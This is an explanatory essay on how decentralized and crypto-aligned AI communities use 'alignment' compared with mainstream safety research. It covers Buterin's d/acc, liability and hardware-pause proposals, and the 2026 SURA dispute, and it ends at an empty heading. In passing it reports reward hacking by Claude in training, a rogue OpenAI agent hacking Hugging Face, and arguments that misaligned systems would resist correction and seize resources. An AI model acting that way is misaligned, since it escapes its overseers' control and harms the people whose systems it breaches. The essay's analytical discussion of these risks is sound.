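# How decentralized and crypto-aligned AI communities understand alignment, compared with mainstream safety research

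## The communities compared and the terms they use

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend. Most people who work on it are at universities, non-profit institutes or frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They start from the worry that a capable system will pursue goals nobody chose or help someone do great harm.

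People who build decentralized AI also use the word "alignment", but they often say that the main danger of advanced AI is control of it by a few companies or states. In decentralized AI, many independent parties share the training, running, ownership or governance of a system. Many builders use blockchains for this, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. If concentrated control is the main danger, a model that does exactly what its owner wants can be a bad outcome. Views vary within both the decentralized AI and mainstream safety communities, and some people belong to both.

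### How goals go wrong in training

Developers train modern AI models on examples rather than programming goals into them. Whenever a model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its internal nodes, called weights, and over many adjustments the mistakes become rarer. Developers cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than a hundred independent experts helped to write. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the process is more like growing something than building it. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt AI development, makes the same comparison.

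One of Amodei's examples shows how indirect the steering is. Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards took up other destructive behaviours unrelated to the original tasks. Amodei thinks this happened because the model had come to see itself as a bad person. Anthropic fixed the problem by inviting Claude to cheat instead, on the ground that this would help the researchers understand their environments. Critics have called experiments like this artificial because the setting more or less implies the bad behaviour. Amodei answers that this one used Anthropic's real production environments, and that ordinary training may contain similar traps that look obvious only in hindsight.

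An AI system may end up with goals its developers did not intend, and the *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes two ways this happens. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them right more often. Or developers may reward the right thing and the system may still learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training could not have revealed the error, because fetching the coin and going to that spot had always earned the same score. MIRI calls choosing a good goal "outer alignment" and getting any chosen goal into the system "inner alignment". It considers the inner problem more basic, since current methods score what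 a system does and offer no way to install a particular goal or verify that it is there.

A wrong goal is harmless in the coin-collector but becomes serious in a more capable system. A system that can complete a long task must be good at getting around obstacles, and people who try to correct it or switch it off are obstacles to nearly any goal it might have. It would also have a use for money, influence and computing power, which help with nearly all goals. MIRI concludes that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would resist correction and compete with humans for resources, even without an instinct for self-preservation. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect a system to become harder to supervise as its abilities increasingly exceed its supervisor's. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI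 that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Ngo (2022) had already made the argument in terms of modern machine learning in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. The argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal, which some builders of decentralized AGI question.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments support the claim that training produces unintended goals, but the claim that such goals would lead a very capable system to take control still rests mostly on argument. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) splits that last claim into two premises, that superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity permanently and that they might be motivated to do so. Someone can think the first far-fetched and still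 find the second alarming if they assume the first is true. Carlsmith also grants that "alignment" now covers a much wider set of concerns about how people shape AI behaviour, and this looseness matters a good deal once other communities adopt the word.

### From halting AI to building it

People who accept this account so far still disagree enormously about what to do. MIRI's research leadership thinks human extinction is more than 90% likely unless governments act aggressively and soon, and wants governments to stop development. Amodei rejects the claim that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable. He thinks the pessimists treat a loose argument about incentives as a proof, and assume without good reason that a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, when the models Anthropic studies look far messier inside. He still considers misalignment a real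 risk. His company, Anthropic, trains frontier models and favours laws that start by requiring labs to disclose what they find.

Much of this disagreement is about whether people can learn to align powerful systems by practising on weaker ones. Shah and colleagues assume they can. They suppose that abilities grow without large sudden jumps for a given increase in computing power and research, so developers can learn something about the next generation by testing the current one. They would first try to train an aligned model, then surround it with monitoring and access controls as if it were an untrusted employee. MIRI replies that many of the problems do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on their first attempt with a dangerous system. Experiments on today's models cannot fully settle the dispute, because it is about whether their results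 apply to more powerful systems.

### Misalignment, misuse and concentration of power

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent acting on its own hacked a system at Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish their models. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, calls it the best known of the incidents then public and reports that six more had come to light. In October OpenAI disclosed another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. The company rated two of them critical and took months to discover or disclose them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Incidents like these do not show whether an agent had a goal of its own or only pursued its assigned task far too persistently.

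Misuse means that a person uses a system that works as built to do harm, such as hacking a power grid. Amodei worries most about biology. The few people with the skill to make a plague have mostly had careers and a lot to lose, while the people who might want to make one have mostly lacked the skill. A model that guides anyone through the work would end that accidental protection.

Concentration of power means that a few companies, states or people gain control over others through AI. The central example in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is a head of government who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader, and so no longer needs human supporters for a coup.

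These cases differ in whose intentions are violated. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent did something nobody had asked for. The hacker gets the result they want, against the developer's wishes. In the coup, the system may do what its owner, and even its developer, intended. Some mainstream categories fit this last possibility poorly. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so a developer's use of its own model to seize power would count as neither. They also define "structural risks" as harms that arise among many parties and that no change in one person's behaviour would have prevented, but a deliberate power grab by a single company does not fit easily there either. In any case, they leave structural risks out of scope because those call for new norms and institutions that an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

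Critics from the decentralized side can fairly point to that gap, but it is a gap in one research programme, and others in the mainstream do name the danger. Amodei lists "misuse for seizing power" as a separate category and, in passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, counts AI companies among the sources of risk. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* singles out this passage. A small body of safety research now deals directly with AI-assisted power grabs.

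Progress on one danger can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably follows human goals will follow those of bad people too. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. The same reasoning seems to apply to concentrated power, because a more obedient system most benefits whoever gives the orders. The definition of misalignment in the *International AI Safety Report* covers conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A model that faithfully carries out its developer's plan against everybody else is therefore aligned if judged by the developer's intentions but misaligned if judged by society's.

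### Ledgers, tokens and votes

The blockchain projects share a few terms. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Transactions are grouped into blocks, and cryptography links each block to the one before it. The computers use an agreed procedure to decide which version of the ledger is valid, so no single party can rewrite the record unnoticed. Smart contracts are programs stored on the ledger that run automatically when preset conditions are met.

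A token is a tradable unit on such a ledger, and networks use tokens to make payments, reward work and count votes. AI engineers use the same word for the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) warns that both senses can now apply in one system, where an agent consumes text tokens to reason and spends crypto-assets to pay a bill. In arguments over decentralized AI, "token" nearly always means the ledger kind.

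Stake is tokens that a holder locks into a network in return for weight in its decisions. In some networks, a holder can lose part of their stake for bad work. The survey by Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describes the usual division of labour. "Miners" supply data, computing power or models. "Validators" check what the miners deliver. "Delegators" lock their tokens behind a miner or validator and take a share of the rewards. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. Voting power commonly depends on how many tokens a member holds, so a few large holders can control a DAO even if it is open to everyone.

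Writers on blockchains also use "alignment" to describe incentives. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) lists "misaligned incentive mechanisms" among the faults of ordinary AI markets. The phrase refers to paying the wrong people, or paying people for the wrong things, rather than to a model's goals.

### Who builds decentralized AI

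Some projects aim to build AGI itself by decentralized means. SingularityNET, the oldest prominent one, runs a marketplace where independent developers offer AI services. Its team hopes general intelligence will emerge from a network that no single company owns.

A larger group of networks pay for AI work in tokens. Akash and Render rent out other people's computers, Vana and Ocean trade in data, and Bittensor rewards participants for producing useful machine intelligence. The boundaries between these categories are loose, and papers classify Bittensor differently. *Ratio1* (2025) puts it among the markets for idle processors, Lui and colleagues class it as a training project, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats it as a network for running models.

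Another group develops open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many of these developers have no tie to crypto. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi) and the Swiss public institutions that made Apertus all release models that don't depend on a blockchain. Some developers work in both areas, such as Nous Research, which publishes open-weight models and also builds on the Solana blockchain.

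The last group centres on Ethereum, the blockchain that Vitalik Buterin co-founded, and d/acc, his programme to speed up defensive, decentralized and democratic technology. Its members take safety researchers' concerns about AI risk more seriously than many others in crypto do.

These groups share people as well as ideas. The survey by Lui and colleagues, for instance, has authors from the Ethereum Foundation and from FLock.io, a token network for training models, so its description of such networks as promising may not be impartial. The groups also disagree with each other. In April 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate in which Buterin and Guillaume Verdon argued over whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Verdon is a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose supporters want that progress to go as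 fast as possible with little central steering. Buterin also has doubts about some of the technology. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*, he judged that the hardest of the four to get right was building a single decentralized AI that other applications could trust, though he considered it promising for safety. The more ambitious projects hope to build something similar.

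### What exactly is decentralized

*Defining Decentralization* (Lui et al., 2026) argues that AI research has no common definition of decentralization, and that papers apply the term to systems that are centralized by the standards of classical network theory. In federated learning, for example, participants keep their own data and send only model updates, but all the updates go to one central server. Lui and colleagues propose five measures (data, computing, ownership of the model, incentives and governance) and accept a system as decentralized if it meets "some or all" of them. As worded, this generous test could admit a network that pays its contributors in tokens even if one company owns the model.

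At the chip layer, a few firms design and make the processors that frontier AI needs, and a few more own most of them. Regulators could use that concentration, because large stocks of chips are easy to find, count and withhold. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) treats the same concentration as the bottleneck that decentralized training should target. Token markets for computing spread the ownership and rental of chips but not their manufacture, and they began small. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) counted 85 of Nvidia's A100 processors on offer through Akash, compared with perhaps 5,400 at a mid-sized AI company.

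At the training layer, a company can rent scattered chips and still run the whole job itself. Training one model across many sites is different and harder. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) further distinguishes training at several sites under one coordinator, which large labs also do, from training by many contributors with no central coordinator.

Open-weight developers publish the weights of their models. The *International AI Safety Report* lists difficulties specific to open weights: developers cannot recall a model once it is published, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors its use on private machines. The report also describes large benefits for research and for people with few resources.

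Inference, or running a model, is decentralized in a simple sense when many people run their own copies. Networks such as Petals go further and split a single request among machines in different places whose owners need not trust one another. Governance is the power to choose upgrades, decide which work earns rewards and set the model's values. A company, a foundation or a DAO may hold that power.

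A system can be open at one layer and closed at another. DeepSeek's models are decentralized in their weights and in who may run them, but one company trained them and controls their further development. Using a ledger at a given layer also does not make the system safe there. Lui and colleagues acknowledge that a tamper-proof record cannot by itself stop a participant from poisoning the training, and that a mix of different machines may give attackers more ways in.

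### Four questions for every case

People who use the same words for such different things are hard to compare on their slogans. Four questions get closer to what they mean:

1. What does the community want to align, and with whom? It may be a model with its developer's intentions, the participants in a network with the network's purpose, or the AI industry with the public.
2. What disaster does it fear most? A rogue system, a terrorist with a capable assistant and an unremovable ruler call for different precautions, and some precautions against one make another likelier.
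3. What does centralization do to that disaster? *Incentivized Symbiosis* (2024) presents blockchains as checks and balances on AI power. Amodei doubts that many AI systems would hold one another in check, because they share training methods and may all fail in the same way, and because attack may be easier than defence. Both positions can be partly right, since a balance among owners is not the same thing as a balance among AI systems.
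4. What does it build in response? Declared fears are cheap. If a project warns of runaway AI and builds only a payment system, or warns of monopoly and leaves most of the votes with its founders, the design is better evidence of its priorities than the manifesto.

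## Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin fears both a rogue superintelligence and a ruler nobody can remove, and d/acc is his attempt to address both. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, the last meaning that people should accelerate some technologies more than others. Buterin wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority.

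*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) set out the idea of defensive acceleration a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto praising technology and markets. Buterin thanked people with very different views on AI for their comments, including Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm a16z.

### Extinction and permanent rule

Buterin is enthusiastic about technology in general. He points out that even the world wars barely interrupt a century-long rise in life expectancy, and he thinks delaying progress by a decade would do great harm. He makes an exception for AI, which he regards as a new type of mind that could overtake human abilities, and he therefore compares it to the origin of life rather than to the printing press.

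Buterin fears extinction for much the same reasons as MIRI. He writes that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system the goal of protecting humans in a way that would survive the first unexpected situation. He considers the argument speculative but worth some worry, because it has held up to more than ten years of scrutiny. He also cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average.

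Even a friendly superintelligence worries Buterin. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would like to live in, they most often chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which machine Minds look after humans very well and run everything that matters. Buterin thinks the humans there are pets. In Star Trek, the computers still take orders, but he doubts that this arrangement could last, because societies that let their machines decide would outcompete those that waited for humans, and a much smarter machine could probably persuade its owner to set it free.

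Buterin worries that people could use AI to make their rule permanent. Even despots used to have limited reach and attention, so their opponents could regroup far away. Modern transport weakened the limit of distance, and AI could remove the limit of attention, because software can monitor everyone and interpret the data. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that a political elite of 500, or a board of five, could use similar tools to hold down a whole country. Robot armies would also replace soldiers who might refuse an order.

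Many plans for preventing extinction would make this kind of rule more likely. One proposal is for a single multinational consortium to build superintelligence. Buterin expects that if it succeeded, the consortium would become a minimal world government. He objects to plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. An example had just occurred at OpenAI, whose non-profit board was supposed to stop the company from doing anything catastrophic. When the board tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, its five members acted on secret information and would not explain themselves until employees threatened to quit.

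Buterin also ran nine small online polls. Each asked whether people would rather see one body monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. The monopolist varied between a company, a government and a multinational body. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin grants that the samples were small. A bigger weakness is that people who follow the co-founder of Ethereum probably distrust monopolies already, so the polls are poor evidence of public opinion. Based on the results, he suggested that an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, with compulsory open source for whatever remained legal, might be more popular than licensing a few developers.

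Opponents of a single global project usually prefer many AIs of similar strength that hold one another in check. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI" and doubts that it would be stable. He points to Ethereum, which has tried for years to stop any one program from running most of its network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45% only because people kept working at it. A superintelligent AI that could improve itself might pull ahead quickly, leaving nobody strong enough to restore the balance. Buterin also argues that even a stable balance among AIs would leave humans as pets. On this point he is closer to Amodei than to many builders of decentralized AI.

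### Why easy defence favours freedom

D/acc rests on the claim that free societies survive more easily when technology favours defence over attack. Buterin counts as an attack anything that harms other people's interests enough that they feel they must react. When attack is easy, people cannot protect themselves, so they fight until the strongest party rules, or someone offers protection and then stays in charge. Easier defence makes people less dependent on a protector, and a society with a weak centre can survive. Buterin therefore argues that people who want to stay free should develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology. They have to do so deliberately, he adds, because the pursuit of profit will not lead them to it. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed on a treaty.

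His favourite historical case is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and whose mountains make it hard to invade. The peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, kept their independence in a similar way, while the open Eurasian steppe had the opposite kind of politics. These cases illustrate the claim but don't prove much, because mountains can protect a warlord as well as a canton. Buterin notes that local strongmen can rob and oppress people when the central ruler is far away.

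His modern examples are more convincing. Secure computers give governments less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers, and vaccines that arrive quickly give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease. Buterin had also seen how badly decentralized groups handle punishment. Gitcoin, a platform that funds public goods, let users vote money to projects but gave them no way to vote against one. At his suggestion, it began letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many of them hated it. Because such communities find it much easier to reward than to punish, they have a particular interest in tools that make punishment less necessary.

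The principle came from the AI safety community. Researchers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, call it differential technology development. Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. This shared origin may help explain why the safety community received d/acc warmly. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, introduced the essay as one he particularly liked.

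Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains each part of the programme by describing what goes wrong without it. People who want defence under central control forget that the central authority may itself cause the disaster. He points to the possibility that government-funded research started the Covid pandemic, and to the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus was airborne. People who want defence and decentralization without acceleration will lose to whoever quietly keeps developing. Buterin finds that many people excited about decentralized AI give little thought to defence. He thinks their approach may prevent a global dictatorship, but it would leave the world exposed to catastrophe and has no good answer if AIs as a whole come to overpower humans.

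### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and splits the physical half by scale. Large-scale defence includes missile shields, but he thinks people underrate resilience, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. One of his examples of resilience is Starlink, the satellite internet service that has helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. Starlink also shows how hard it is to satisfy every "d" at once, because a single company, SpaceX, owns it.

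Small-scale physical defence is mostly biological. The technologies he favours include far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs in occupied rooms. To illustrate defence without compulsion, the 2025 essay imagines a pandemic in 2042, using invented numbers. Pocket testers detect the virus in the air, buildings already filter most of it out, and 60% of people choose to wear masks when their tester beeps and to stay at home when they are infected. Together, these measures bring transmission below one new infection per case, so the outbreak shrinks.

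In the world of bits, Buterin classifies defences by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He uses the term cyber defence for protection against attacks where they agree at once, such as a break-in to a digital wallet. His main example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A person could use one to prove to a website that they are a citizen of some country and have not signed up before, without revealing who they are. The site can then keep out fake accounts without collecting passports.

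Information defence covers cases where people disagree about who is at fault, such as misleading political claims. Here Buterin admires Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. It displays the notes that people across the political spectrum rate as helpful, rather than those with the most votes, so one large faction cannot easily decide what counts as true.

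Buterin lists three ways an AI could take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Cyber, biological and information defence respectively counter these threats. Their appeal is that they work the same way whoever the attacker is. Filtering a hospital's air, for example, helps protect it from both a rogue AI and a terrorist with an AI assistant, so people can start work without first agreeing on which is the greater threat.

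### Short timelines and the case for liability

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from the safety community, which argued that these defences may not be ready in time. General AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three, which is too soon to improve the ventilation in every building, although fifty years would be enough to build all the defences. On the shorter timeline, people would also have to slow down the dangerous work, which means regulation that powerful people will dislike. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals. In the second, he said what he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

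Buterin distrusts rules that fit only today's technology. His example is SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Because the threshold was so high, he did not share the common complaint that the bill threatened open source. But soon afterwards DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers began to shift computing power from training models to running them, so training cost became a poor sign of danger. He also worries that militaries are the most likely to build a catastrophic AI, and governments tend to exempt them from AI safety laws.

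Buterin's first choice is liability, which lets people sue whoever causes them harm. He would put it mainly on users, because they decide what an AI does. Users who have to pay for damage will want tools that follow instructions closely, and will avoid autonomous agents that might do something they didn't ask for. Putting liability on users also gives companies less reason to keep their models closed or spy on customers.

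Many users could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, though, and some are anonymous. Buterin answers that the average customer of an AI company has money and will demand products that do not expose them to lawsuits. He still accepts that someone with a lot of money must have a reason to be careful, so he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it. He describes this as a tax on control, because a company that gives up control over its model should owe less than one that keeps it. Open-weight developers would therefore owe less, which Buterin thinks is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed.

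He also suggests extending liability to a less familiar group, the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. If an agent broke into a laboratory's computers and used them to make a pathogen, the laboratory would share the liability. This would give everyone who runs important equipment a reason to secure it, and would fund defence without a central planner, though it seems harsh on the victim of a hack.

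No one would be left to sue after human extinction, so liability can reduce that risk only indirectly, by making people careful about smaller disasters with similar causes. Buterin concedes that liability does not constrain militaries and other actors above the law.

### A pause built into the hardware

If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would support a way to pause AI worldwide. He wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a cut that large could decide whether humans win a fast struggle against a runaway AI, and that people would achieve far more in a year of emergency than in many years of complacency.

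The simpler versions would require owners to register AI hardware and prove where it is. Buterin prefers a cryptographic version, in which manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer devices. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would each publish a digital signature. The chip would let the machine keep running only if it received all three.

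The main protection against abuse is that the weekly signatures would be the same for every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down a rival's machines while leaving a friend's running, or exempt an army. Buterin suggests that the hardware could also demand proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone could read them. A law ordering companies to switch off their machines could include exemptions, and he expects that it soon would. He contrasts his scheme with American export controls, which restrict other countries' access to chips on the assumption that one's own side can be trusted.

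Buterin also argues that the scheme would be hard to abuse or extend. The ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. People would resist putting the chip in laptops because they would have to go online every week for a signature. And because the scheme aims for 90–99% rather than everything, nobody would need to force it on small countries or search people's homes.

The scheme is still a form of central control, though an unusual one. Since all three signatures are necessary, any one body could stop most of the world's large-scale computing by withholding its own. None of them could use this power to give itself a lead in AI, but any of them could threaten everyone with a shutdown, and the threat would grow as hospitals, banks and governments came to depend on AI. Buterin does not name the three bodies or explain who would appoint their leaders. He relies on random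 inspections to catch hardware without the chip, so somebody would also have to run an inspectorate with access to military data centers. The scheme would still give its operators much less power than a licensing system would, because they could not decide who may build what.

The pause is in tension with other parts of the decentralized AI movement. It works only while a few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced chips, and many builders want to end that concentration. It also leaves 1–10% of computing power running, and people could do more with that remainder as they get better at training models across scattered consumer machines.

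Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. A pause is meant to gain time for d/acc to build defences, which may come too late without regulation. If those defences are never built, regulation would eventually stop working.

### Attacks without a good defence

Some attacks may have no adequate defence, however quickly defensive technology develops. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and Buterin classes them as favouring attack. He told 80,000 Hours that one area where attackers have the advantage is not in itself a failure. That seems right, since the world has lived with nuclear weapons for decades, but it has done so partly through treaties, deterrence and tight control of uranium, which are closer to the centralized measures that d/acc hopes to avoid.

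Buterin is encouraged that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next fixes it, as happened with smog, acid rain and the ozone layer. This history fits AI poorly in one respect. People lived with each of those problems for years before fixing it, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence that could kill everyone, which is MIRI's central worry.

Defensive technology can also be used to attack, which makes Buterin wary of military work. In the same interview he pointed out that Ukraine, which barely has a navy, had cheaply destroyed a large part of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But someone who joins a weapons company to help a country defend itself may see the product used in a very different war a year later. Cyber defence has a similar problem, because a tool that finds flaws for owners to repair will find the same flaws for a thief. Buterin accepts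 that the categories of offence and defence are blurred at the edges, but replies that nobody abandons the idea of freedom because its edges are blurred too.

### What d/acc offers on alignment

None of these defences would give a superintelligence the right goals. Air filters and secure software reduce what a hostile system can do, but Buterin doesn't expect people with hand-held tools to hold out against a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than they do. He also believes somebody will eventually build such a mind unless a world government monitors every small group with a few processors.

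Buterin proposes that humans gradually merge with AI. For now, developers would build tools that keep a person involved at every step, such as an image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. Later, brain-computer interfaces would cut the delay between a thought and the machine's response from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement might follow, and perhaps the uploading of minds to computers. He also sees this as a safer path to alignment, because people who give feedback on each decision have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI. It would also give developers something to build, whereas the safety movement has mainly told them to stop.

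The proposal is vulnerable to Buterin's own argument against Star Trek. If societies that keep humans in charge lose to societies that do not, then the early stages of merging would lose in the same way, because a slow human brain still checks each step. People would have to develop the interfaces before anyone built a fully autonomous superintelligence, or hold back the autonomous systems until the interfaces were ready. Buterin's pause might provide some of that time. He does not explain how to check whether the AI half of a merged mind has the goals its human half intends, which is MIRI's "inner alignment" problem in a new setting. Open-source interfaces, which he wants for security, would let outsiders inspect the code, but inspecting code is different from reading a trained model's goals.

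### The debate with e/acc

Many people in crypto reject even this much steering. Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder, is a physicist who posts on X as Beff Jezos. He runs Extropic, which develops a new kind of AI chip, so his interest in faster AI is commercial as well as philosophical. He bases his philosophy on physics, treating the growth of civilization as part of a natural tendency for systems to capture and use more energy. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he mocked other developers for building an artificial god and described his own side as building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Someone who sees progress this way has little reason to think a committee could or should redirect it.

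Buterin has some sympathy for e/acc. He agrees that regulators delay too many drugs, and calls d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc. But he rejects the idea that an impersonal "techno-capital machine" solves problems by itself. He is also uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for American weapons, which seems to rest on the assumption that the strongest military power will always be on the right side.

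His debate with Verdon, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), first aired on 25 March on the podcast of a16z's crypto arm, and the firm's main show repeated it two weeks later. In the hosts' summary, e/acc holds that progress is the only path forward, while d/acc holds that careless acceleration could lead to a loss of control. They also discussed surveillance, concentrated power, and whether people should run AI on their own open hardware. The setting was not neutral, since one of the hosts, a16z crypto's technology chief Eddy Lazzarin, has also appeared in an episode that a16z titled "The Case Against an AI Pause".

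Both sides value open source and wide access, but for different reasons. Reason asked in its headline whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms. The comparison implies that people are safe from powerful institutions when everyone has strong AI of their own. Buterin replies, in effect, that attackers still have the advantage when everyone is well armed, and that people need defences more than weapons.

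Buterin and Verdon also differ over timing. According to the crypto news site Coinlive, Buterin said in the debate that he was not against artificial general intelligence, but that the world would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile, but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. He also questioned whether humanity can choose the eight-year path, which is a large concession to Verdon's side. Even if his hardware pause worked as designed, it would provide only one or two of those four years.

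## The 2026 dispute over letting safety-minded companies race ahead

Eight months after his debate with Verdon, Buterin got into an argument with Scott Alexander, a writer on the safety side. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and is one of the most widely read authors among people who worry about AI. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an uncontrolled surge in AI abilities ends in oligarchy or extinction. In the autumn of 2026 he published "Against SURA" on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers debate. He argued that people who fear superintelligence should not press the more careful companies to stop building it while the less careful ones carry on. Several safety writers criticized the post in early November, and Buterin joined them on 28 November.

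### What Alexander opposes and what he wants

SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is Scott Alexander's name for a set of demands that he thinks have become popular in the safety community. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that follows AI closely, quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). Under SURA, companies that take misalignment seriously are morally obliged to stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their own company is better than its competitors. Countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect China to keep racing. Alexander adds that SURA comes with no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

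He does want AI development to pause, provided everyone pauses together. He calls this Plan A, a name he took from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In the group's version, described in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips into data centers that auditors from both countries could inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project running on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. AIs at that level would spend roughly the next ten years working on alignment inside data centers built to contain them.

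Like Buterin's hardware pause, this depends on only a few companies making advanced chips. But it would last much longer and put AI under two governments. Other countries would follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits, but as observers with little real vote. Alexander describes including them as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. In "Against SURA" he uses "Plan A" more loosely, for any plan that works toward a global pause.

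Plan C applies if no such agreement is reached. Mowshowitz reports that Alexander uses the name for everything other than Plan A, but the version Alexander defends is more specific. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) summarizes it as a plan in which the companies that take alignment seriously first race to widen their lead over the rest. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, those companies, or possibly just one of them, pause, put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

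In Alexander's plan, nobody forces the racing companies to stop. He wants the safe AI to come out "at the last possible moment" before they win, so they must still be racing, and the careful companies have only as much time for alignment work as their lead gives them. Some accounts make the plan sound harsher than his own words support. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes a single supposedly safe company taking a decisive lead and halting rival development worldwide.

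SURA threatens that lead. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks that Plan A is the best plan but probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances lies in Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that nobody cheats, while Plan C needs companies whose people take alignment seriously. If those people resign or those companies stop, Alexander expects Plan C to have little chance when it is needed. He thinks SURA would also hurt Plan A's chances.

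The economics blogger Nicholas Decker defended Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that companies can reduce the risk by taking costly precautions, such as monitoring training more closely or delaying when a situation looks risky, but that they can do this only if they have some market power and a lead over the trailing companies. In his view, if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this does not affect his views.) Many builders of decentralized AI regard market power as the danger itself, so to agree with Decker they would have to accept it as a means to safety.

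### A pause that one company could end

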